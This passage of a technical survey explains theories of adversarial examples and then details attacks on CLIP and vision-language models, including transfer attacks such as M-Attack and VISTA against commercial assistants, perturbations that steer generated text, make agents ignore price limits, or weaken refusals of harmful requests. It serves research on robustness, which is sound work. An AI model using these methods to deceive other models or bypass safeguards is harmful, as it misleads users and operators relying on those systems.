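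Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Under attack at ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them largely from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. When the researchers increased ε along the attack direction for one image, a deep network's class scores changed in straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. So adversarial images fill broad regions rather than the small, isolated pockets that older explanations suggested.

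"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests a network of radial basis function units, which respond only to inputs near a stored point. The network misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Less linear behaviour thus made the errors less confident but did not prevent them. These units also generalise poorly to new images, so they are not a practical replacement.

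*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly. Many networks divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The straight path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, and paths in the fast gradient sign direction tended to cross more boundaries than paths in random directions. This refutes the strict version of the account, which predicts that the path would stay within one region or very few. The account may still hold approximately, because the slopes may change only a little at each boundary, and the small gains can still add up. But the slopes clearly change somewhat, since PGD would otherwise gain nothing by measuring them again after every step. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that less linear classifiers have not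 proved more robust.

The calculation also leaves out the size of the clean score. Suppose half the weights are positive, and an image is white wherever the weight is positive and black everywhere else. Its score would be about 75, and a shift of 2.36 would not matter. High dimension alone does not guarantee small margins, so the linear argument also needs the premise that real images match the weights poorly enough to produce them.

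### Errors in high-dimensional space

A second explanation starts from the fact that even good classifiers make some mistakes. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied how far a typical input lies from the nearest mistake. Instead of images, they used an artificial task: classifying points by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points.

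PGD still found errors. The researchers restricted the attack to the sphere on which each point started, so the correct answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a starting point to the nearest error found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

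Their theorem links the distance to the error rate. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. For 99% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the distance is at most about 0.10. To double it, the model would have to reduce its error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. In 150,528 dimensions, the limit at 99% accuracy falls to 0.006.

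The theorem follows from an isoperimetric inequality, which gives the least a set can grow when surrounded by a border of fixed width. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the simplest case, in which a disc grows less than any other flat shape of the same area. On a sphere, the corresponding shape is a cap around one pole. If a model has 1% error, its mistakes are as far as possible from the other points when they form such a cap. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap containing 1% of the surface must extend almost to the equator, which leaves most points only a short distance from the cap.

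*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) applies similar reasoning to whole classes. If a class takes up enough of the sphere, nearly all its points lie close to its boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. The paper then considers images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which are closer to real data.

These results depend on how the data are distributed. Gilmer and colleagues drew their points evenly from the spheres, but photographs do not fill pixel space evenly. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so an image of independently chosen random pixels almost never looks like one. If real images occupy a small and irregular part of the space, a classifier's errors could lie far from most of them.

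In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out that a bound by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, which covers every possible classifier, would also apply to human vision. The bound therefore doesn't explain why people easily recognise images that fool networks. Ilyas and colleagues make a similar objection, noting that researchers have trained reasonably robust networks on standard datasets.

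Gilmer and colleagues' task has a perfect solution, and a simple quadratic network found it with unlimited training data. With only a million training points, the same network made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect solution requires. The researchers also trained a network starting from a perfect solution. Its average loss fell, but adversarial examples reappeared after 1,000 steps because training minimizes average loss and puts no special weight on the worst case. High-dimensional geometry can therefore explain why very rare errors lie so close to typical inputs, but it does not show that errors are unavoidable.

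Two recent papers extend the geometric approach. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, at any fixed depth and for a common type of unit. Because these networks are untrained, learning from data cannot be the only cause of vulnerability. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes the vulnerability of trained networks to their perceptual manifolds, roughly the sets of inputs that a network treats as the same concept. According to this paper, these manifolds have too many dimensions, and removing adversarial examples may require reducing that number.

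### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. A classifier trained for accuracy uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. It can use a faint texture that occurs mostly in pictures of dogs as readily as it uses a dog's ears.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes each image by the allowed perturbation that lowers y·f(x) the most. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify clean images, but an attacker can make it favour the wrong class.

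To test whether such features exist in real images, they trained one network on adversarial images with apparently wrong labels and tested it on ordinary images with correct ones. The experiment on CIFAR-10 had four steps:

1. Train a standard network in the usual way.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, then use 100 steps of PGD to perturb the image towards that class within an L2 budget of 0.5.
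3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a cat may now have the label "deer".
4. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

In one version, the researchers chose each target class at random, so the visible object was almost unrelated to the new label. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat image was labelled "deer". A network that learned to recognise visible cats from the second version would call every cat in the test set a deer.

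They repeated the experiment with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones such as dog and bird. The new networks had the following accuracies on unaltered test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
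| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target classes. If they had worked only through flaws specific to the first network, training on pictures of perturbed cats could not have taught the second network to recognise real deer.

A possible weakness of the random version is that a perturbation might also add faint traces of the target's robust features. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy. Leakage is a weaker objection to the fixed version, because its visible features point to the wrong answer. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the accuracies fell to 25.2% for random targets and 5.8% for the fixed rule.

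In the reverse experiment, they removed fragile features from the training data. For each image, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations in an adversarially trained network's last internal layer matched those for the original. A new network trained on the resulting images in the ordinary way had a clean accuracy of 84.1%. Its robust accuracy was 48.3% at an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for a network trained the same way on the original images. Robustness therefore depends partly on which patterns the training images contain.

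*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the relabelling experiment to five medical datasets and finds useful non-robust features there too. But not every adversarial image uses them. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing useful, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and distinguishes them from examples that exploit non-robust features.

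*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them, not only pass a test with the same labels. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises the resulting criticism that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only in supervised training, where every image has a class label. Even if this is right, the relabelling result stands, because it concerns supervised classifiers. But the same features may not explain the vulnerability of CLIP, which learned from captions.

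### Why perturbations transfer

If two networks rely on the same fragile patterns, a perturbation that reverses those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on the images perturbed towards the next class using a ResNet-50, then measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. The designs that scored higher were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are a small sample, but Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same pattern. He designed them not to fool other networks, and a new network trained on images containing them did not classify well.

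Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They gave adversarial digits made for a deep network to two simpler models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function network. When the deep network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the radial basis function network. The two accounts of transfer are compatible, since models that had learned the same patterns would likely have similar weights.

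*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer explanation, based on the observation that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles. For example, if a two-dimensional layer stores three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart, moving the layer's state one unit directly away from the second concept also raises the reading for the first by half a unit. An attacker can use this overlap to change one concept by acting on another.

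Stevinson and colleagues found that overlap was enough to create vulnerability in artificial tasks where they could control it. The perturbations that PGD found matched the best ones calculated from the overlap. Networks trained on similar data developed similar overlaps, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks without requiring fragile patterns in the images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes a related argument. However, researchers cannot control overlap this way in a large image classifier, so the artificial tasks show that overlap can cause vulnerability but not how much it causes in practice.

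Adversarial perturbations do not always transfer between networks, and any explanation of transfer should allow for this. In Szegedy and colleagues' original experiment, small perturbations transferred much less often to a network trained on the other half of the data. Both halves should contain the same general patterns, so some of the first network's vulnerability probably came from its particular training sample.

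### Robust learning needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues asked how many training examples a robust classifier needs. They modelled two classes as Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, centred on opposite points θ and −θ. Each coordinate of θ is typically about 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). When d is large, a single coordinate is therefore weak evidence of the class.

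By combining all the coordinates, a learner can use a single labelled example as its weight vector and classify at least 99% of new points correctly, because most of the noise cancels when the model adds up thousands of products. An attacker prevents this cancellation. As in the linear argument, the worst perturbation moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and every noisy weight adds to that sum. Averaging k examples reduces the noise in each weight by a factor of √k, so removing noise of size d^(1/4) takes a number of examples proportional to √d.

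At a fixed ε, robust learning in this model requires about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The √d factor describes growth with dimension and does not predict how many photographs a real network requires. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm. With too few examples, one fixed perturbation per class can prevent any learner from telling the two classes apart. The same perturbation therefore works across many inputs and all learning methods, which is another possible reason for transfer.

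Robust training does not need more data under every data model. If every clean value is either −1 or +1, a classifier can round each input value to the nearer of the two. This removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training on MNIST, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A defence's success against attacks on MNIST is therefore poor evidence that it will work on photographs.

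The experiments on photographs agree qualitatively with the theory. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its training images even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy leveled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

More training data of the usual kind does not necessarily make a classifier robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much training data reduced the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, by only about 3 percentage points on average, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by about 13. This comparison does not refute the theorem, which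 concerns learners meant to withstand a fixed perturbation budget. The attacks included visible masks, corruptions and changes of style, with no limit on ε, and most of the models had ordinary training.

Zimmerli and colleagues also describe a closer test of the theory on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose with model size and the amount of synthetic training data, then levelled off near 90%. This supports the theory, although the plateau was partly due to attack images that people also misclassified.

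### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

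When η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of 10,000 of them has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature towards the other class. The average then has a mean of 0.03 in the wrong direction, and a classifier that relies on it is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because the attack barely changes that feature.

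Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ in this data model has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from pairs of inputs that look the same. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. In the other 95%, the strong feature is right, and an attacker can reverse the weak ones. The attacked inputs look exactly like the first group but have the opposite label. A classifier with 1% overall error gets at most a fifth of the first group wrong, so it can get at most a fifth of their attacked counterparts right, which is 19% of all inputs.

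*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered points in this model are not proper adversarial examples. The attacker has changed most of the evidence about the class, so someone who knew the full data distribution but not that an attack had occurred would also choose the other label. A photograph of a dog, by contrast, still clearly shows a dog after a change of 4/255.

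*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) tested whether real image classes overlap in this way by measuring the L-infinity distance between each training image and the nearest one from another class. If all these distances are at least 2r, a classifier that chooses the nearest class can withstand every perturbation smaller than r, because the perturbed image is still closer to its own class than to any other.

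| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance | Attack budget in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. In all four datasets, half the smallest distance is larger than the attack budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification. In their CIFAR-10 test, adversarial training gave a robust accuracy about 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for several methods.

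Separation in L-infinity is a weak requirement. Two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, and pictures of different objects nearly always have at least one value that differs by more. The classifier in the proof also needs the distance from an input to every possible image of each class, which a finite training set cannot provide. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover particular datasets and do not establish perfect accuracy on all images of the same kind. Their result shows that a robust classifier can exist for these images, but not that anyone can learn it from the available data.

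### Which explanations can be true together

The linear account, fragile features and the accuracy trade-off fit together most closely. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the accurate classifier is linear and takes thousands of weak but useful features as inputs, so an attacker can fool it by changing each one slightly. The linear account explains how these small changes add up, and the feature account explains why training gave those inputs any weight. The larger need for data also fits, because Ilyas and colleagues reason that a robust learner must ignore fragile features and therefore gets less usable information from each image.

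The main disagreement is over whether vulnerability is inevitable. If the classes in real images are as well separated as Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest, no theorem that rules out every robust classifier at the usual perturbation sizes can apply to them. Gilmer and colleagues' result is consistent with this separation. Their spheres are 0.3 apart and a perfect classifier exists, but networks with extremely low error rates still made mistakes near most points.

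Ilyas and colleagues illustrate a similar possibility for fragile features with an example in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces another that is accurate and fragile. Both do equally well on clean data, so adding more clean data would not make ordinary training favor the robust classifier.

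## Attacks on vision-language models through the image

CLIP's classes are sentences that a user can rewrite at any time, and many systems use its image encoder without a class list. An attacker can therefore target CLIP's answer for one list of classes, or the image embedding from which CLIP computes every answer. The attack on the embedding also affects language models that receive images through this kind of encoder.

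### Attacking zero-shot classification

Write f for the image encoder, g for the text encoder and t_c for the sentence that describes class c. CLIP gives class c the probability

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp\big(s\cos(f(x),\, g(t_c))\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(s\cos(f(x),\, g(t_k))\big)}$$

where s is the learned factor, usually about 100. The attacker runs PGD on the pixels to maximise −log p_y(x + δ), where y is the correct class. This loss rises at a rate of s·p_c with the similarity of a wrong class c, and changes at a rate of s·(p_y − 1) with the similarity of the correct class. In the earlier example, the probabilities of dog, cat and car were about 95%, 5% and 0.01%, so the three slopes are about −4.75, +4.74 and +0.01. The attack puts nearly all its effort into the gap between dog and its closest competitor, and almost none into car.

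Undefended CLIP fails this test even at 1/255, a single brightness step. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues attacked three versions of CLIP with ten PGD steps in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025). Dong, Zhang and colleagues attacked one of those versions with twenty steps. In the encoder names below, ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches. B and L mean base and large, and the last number is the patch width in pixels.

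| CLIP image encoder | Measured by | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Robust accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Dong, Zhang and colleagues | 59.1% | 1.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | Zhu and colleagues | 62.1% | 1.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Zhu and colleagues | 67.6% | 0.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | Zhu and colleagues | 73.9% | 2.5% |

The larger model gives little protection. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it is nearly 12 points ahead of ViT-B/32 on clean images but only 1.4 points ahead under attack.

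Results vary more between datasets. Over the 15 that Dong, Zhang and colleagues used, average accuracy fell from 64.9% to 7.2%. On STL-10, which has ten broad classes, it fell from 97.2% to 38.5%, and on a set of aircraft models it fell from 20.1% to zero. Having few classes does not by itself keep accuracy from collapsing. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs that also has ten classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 38.3% to 0.05%. On a set of microscope images with only two classes, it fell from 52.3%, which is about chance, to 0.08%, because an attacker who knows the correct label can turn almost every lucky guess into a mistake. CLIP probably does better on STL-10 because there is a larger gap between the best similarity and the next one, a gap that is small whenever CLIP is unsure.

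These differences disappear at a budget of 4/255. Zhu and colleagues measured robust accuracies between 0% and 0.6% on nine datasets other than ImageNet, in line with Su and Balogh's result at the same budget.

### Attacking the embedding

The zero-shot attack requires the correct label and the list of classes. An attack on the embedding requires neither. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, give its two common forms. The untargeted form pushes the embedding away from its clean value,

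$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2$$

and the targeted form pulls it towards the embedding of another image, x_t:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|f(x+\delta) - f(x_t)\|^2$$

The target can also be a sentence, in which case the attacker maximises the cosine similarity between f(x + δ) and the sentence's text embedding. The procedure differs from PGD only in its loss. In the untargeted form, the distance is at its minimum of zero at the clean image, so the gradient is also zero and the first step would leave the image unchanged. Zini and colleagues avoid this by adding Gaussian noise with a scale of one millionth before the first step. PGD's usual random start has the same effect.

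The attacker can use any photograph, without labels, because the attack compares the altered image with the original. The attack also affects other tasks because they rely on the encoder for all their information about the image. A classifier with any list of classes, an image search engine and a captioning model may all start from the embedding f(x). If the attacker could make f(x + δ) exactly equal to f(x_t), every component that takes only this embedding would behave as if it had received the target image.

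In practice a much smaller movement can be enough. The dog photograph had a similarity of 0.28 with the dog sentence and 0.25 with the cat sentence. Suppose the two sentences have a similarity of 0.9 with each other. Their embeddings are then √(2 − 1.8), or about 0.45, apart, and the image embedding lies 0.03/0.45, or about 0.067, from the boundary between the two answers. Turning the image embedding slightly less than four degrees in the right direction moves it across the boundary. An untargeted embedding attack isn't optimized for that direction, so it has to turn the embedding further before the label changes. For a single known task, the label-based attack therefore uses its perturbation budget more efficiently. But the damage from the embedding attack extends beyond dogs and cats, because once the embedding has moved far enough, changing the class sentences won't restore correct classification.

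### From the encoder to generated text

To control the text that a model such as LLaVA generates, an attacker has to change the image's patch embeddings rather than a single embedding of the whole image. The attacker can compute the perturbation in two ways. The first backpropagates a loss on the answer's text through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels. The second uses a loss on the encoder's output, without involving the language model, and relies on the changed embeddings to produce a wrong answer.

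NVIDIA's traffic-light example is of the first kind. The model scores every possible next token, and the loss is the score of "stop" minus the score of "go". After four optimisation steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight steps "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty by 13.7 to 5.6, which makes "go" more than 3,000 times as likely as "stop". The engineers then targeted "eject" in the same way and got that answer too, although the question was whether to stop or go. A generative model is in effect a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary, and developers who build an application on it may have planned for only two of those classes.

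An attack through the full model depends on one question, and the attacker has to run the language model at every step. Zini and colleagues avoided both problems by attacking only the image encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested. On one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success, while the encoder attack took about 100 seconds. If a model encodes the image before combining it with the question, it uses the same altered embeddings to answer every question about that image.

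For the targeted test, the researchers randomly paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with target photographs and ran the attack for 50 steps on each. The model then described the altered photograph in one sentence, and a separate, small language model judged whether that sentence matched the description of the target. In the untargeted test, the attack succeeded if the judge found that the main idea, object or action had changed. The budgets are on the 0–1 scale, so 0.05 is about 13/255 and 0.20 is 51/255.

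| Model | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Making a model describe an image incorrectly is far easier than making it give a description the attacker has chosen. Pairing images with targets at random makes the targeted task hard, since the attack may have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Some pairs are more alike, and in one example Granite-Vision describes a military tank as an ambulance.

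Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks. I would be slower to credit the model than the table invites.

The untargeted attack succeeds on the model 93% of the time, so its encoder is easy to disturb. Quadrupling the budget does not raise the targeted attack's success rate, but an attack that optimises badly on this encoder would produce the same pattern as a robust model.

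Adversarial images can cause harms beyond wrong captions. Zini and colleagues cite experiments on driving models in which such images changed the vehicle's path in 70% of physical trials. They also cite work by Qi and colleagues showing that an optimised image can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Transfer to commercial models

The attacks so far need the encoder's weights, which the companies behind GPT, Gemini and Claude do not publish. An attacker can instead compute the perturbation on open encoders and hope that it transfers to the closed model. Yunqing Zhao and colleagues did this in 2023 with AttackVLM, using CLIP and a similar model, BLIP. They found that moving the image's embedding towards that of a target picture worked better than moving it towards that of a target sentence. A likely reason is that CLIP's image and text embeddings form two separate clusters,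 as Zhu and colleagues' plots show. An image embedding moved towards a sentence may therefore end up in a region where no real picture lies.

AttackVLM hardly works on later commercial models. When Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reran it at 16/255 in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, it succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 and Claude-3.5. The main change in their own method, M-Attack, is that each of its 300 steps crops a random region covering between half and all of the image, enlarges the crop to full size and pulls its embedding towards that of the target picture or a crop of it. M-Attack averages the gradient over three CLIP models with different patch sizes. Because every crop has to resemble the target, the perturbation builds up recognisable details of the target instead of noise spread evenly over the picture.

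To score an attack, Li and colleagues had the same commercial model caption the altered image and the target image. The attack succeeded if an automatic similarity score for the two captions was above 0.3. The main test used 100 images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0 | Claude-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

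The attack appears less successful on a second measure. The researchers labelled each target image by hand with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and counted how many appeared in the model's description. On GPT-4o at 16/255, 82% of the descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 54% matched at least half, and only 13% matched all of them. A success rate of 95% therefore means that the model usually described something like the target, but seldom the whole scene.

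Models that reason at length before answering did no better. The rate was 94% on o1, and the rates on the reasoning versions of Gemini-2.0 and Claude-3.7 were within a few points of those on comparable non-reasoning models. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place only in text, after the shared vision components have misread the picture.

A budget of 16/255 may be too large to assume that the image's correct label stays the same. M-Attack's perturbations at this budget have an average L2 length of about 14, while the most efficient perturbations in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments began to affect people at about 9. M-Attack also deliberately adds details of the target to the image. The original object probably remains recognisable, since people in Veerabadran and colleagues' study still named single pictures fairly reliably at 16/255, but a different attack produced those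 pictures. The assumption of an unchanged label is safest at 4/255, where M-Attack succeeds about a quarter of the time on GPT-4o and almost never on Claude-3.5.

Newer models remain vulnerable. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested the original M-Attack and an improved version, M-Attack-V2, on models released in 2026. M-Attack-V2 raised the success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 2025 the original attack had worked far better on OpenAI's model than on Anthropic's, but in these tests it worked better on Anthropic's. The two sets of tests may differ in their details, so the exact changes mean little. Still, the results don't support the idea that each new generation of models is safer from this attack than the one before.

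Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report up to 97% on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method, VISTA, first finds out which parts of the picture matter to a language model:

1. It covers random regions of the image and asks a model for a neutral description, then asks again with prompts that mention or insist on the target.
2. It scores each region by how much covering it changes the description and how readily the model then accepts the target.
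3. It allows the full budget in high-scoring regions and less elsewhere, and optimises the perturbation on a varied set of open encoders.

The 97% figure is the best result for the version that queries the commercial model under attack. A version that queries only an open model, and sends nothing to the commercial model before the final test, reached up to 93%. An attack counted as successful if the commercial model's answer described the target's content instead of the original's. The altered images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of less than about eight brightness steps.

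### What limits transfer

Attacks transfer much less well between dissimilar encoders. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies perturbations that make AI agents ignore price limits, gives a preliminary comparison. Its attack succeeded 82% of the time on the reference CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, and 45% and 39% on SigLIP and InternViT, the two encoders least closely related to CLIP.

The drop in success from one model to another can be far steeper. *MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025) compared three earlier attacks on image-text retrieval, the task of matching pictures to their captions and captions to their pictures. An attack succeeded if the correct match no longer ranked first. Perturbations computed on CLIP ViT-B/16 succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on that model, but only 7% to 24% of the time on two other versions of CLIP, and 2% to 13% on ALBEF and TCL, which combine images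 and text in a different way. These attacks were untargeted, so transfer is not guaranteed even for this easier goal.

The linear account also shows how transfer depends on the two models' gradients. A black-box attacker moves each pixel value by ε in the direction given by the surrogate's slope. Suppose the victim's n slopes all have size m, and the two models agree on the sign of a share q of them. The victim's loss then rises by

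$$\varepsilon \cdot m \cdot n \cdot (2q - 1)$$

The attack has its full white-box effect when the models agree on every sign, and no effect when q = 0.5, because the gains and losses cancel. If the models agree on 60% of the signs, the attacker gets a fifth of the white-box effect and needs a budget of 20/255 to match a white-box attack at 4/255. Real networks are not linear, but the formula helps to explain why one brightness step is enough when the attacker has CLIP's weights, while attacks on commercial models use sixteen.

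Part of the disagreement comes from peculiarities of the surrogate. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on real photographs, on random noise and on the average of all the images in a dataset, then added each perturbation to real photographs. All three kinds fooled the surrogate, although noise and an average image contain almost nothing to recognise. Perturbations from these nearly empty images lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL than perturbations from photographs did, but they still transferred fairly well to a related version of CLIP. They seem to exploit peculiarities of one family of models rather than the content of the picture. Yu and colleagues therefore use the nearly empty image to estimate the model-specific part of the gradient, which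 they subtract at each step.

Optimising harder on the surrogate can make transfer worse. When Li and colleagues matched whole images without cropping, they got the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates and the lowest success on commercial models. Using several surrogates reduces this overfitting. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, perturbations computed on one open model succeeded on GPT-4o 13% of the time, and those computed on another succeeded 16% of the time. Using both models raised the rate to 41%, and adding two more raised it only to 45%.

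Cropping brings a problem of its own, which M-Attack-V2 tries to fix. A vision transformer cuts its input along a fixed grid, so when a crop shifts slightly, every patch contains different pixels and the gradient changes with it. Zhao and colleagues found that gradients from two successive crops in M-Attack had a cosine similarity close to zero, even where the crops overlapped heavily. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of K crops before each step. If the gradient of one crop has variance σ² and the crop-specific errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is at most

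$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging over ten crops reduces the variance to a tenth of its original value if the crops' errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, ten crops reduce it to 28%, and adding more crops can't bring it below 20%. In the experiments, ten crops gave most of the benefit. Averaging and the method's other changes together raised the similarity between successive gradients to only about 0.2.

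Resizing and compression remove part of a perturbation before it reaches the encoder. Halving an image's width and height replaces each block of four pixels with roughly their average, so an attack that raises two of them by eight steps and lowers the other two by eight cancels out, while one that raises all four survives in full. JPEG compression also tends to remove fine patterns more than broad ones, because it stores fine detail less precisely. An attacker who knows the exact processing can include it in the optimisation, but someone attacking a commercial service usually has to guess it. M-Attack's repeated cropping and enlarging tends to produce patterns that work at more than one scale. This should help against resizing, but the attack's success on commercial models could be partly or entirely due to better transfer between encoders.

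A transfer attack that fails to produce the attacker's chosen description may still prevent the model from giving a correct one. In Li and colleagues' tests of three earlier methods, 6% to 21% of failed attacks on GPT-4o and 45% to 76% of those on Gemini-2.0 led the model to describe the picture vaguely, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". A targeted success rate does not capture this effect.

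## Universal perturbations that work on many images and many models

The attacks on CLIP and on commercial models compute a new perturbation for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that an attacker can often skip this work, because one small perturbation can fool a classifier on most photographs. They called such a perturbation universal. Formally, δ is universal for a classifier C if it meets two conditions:

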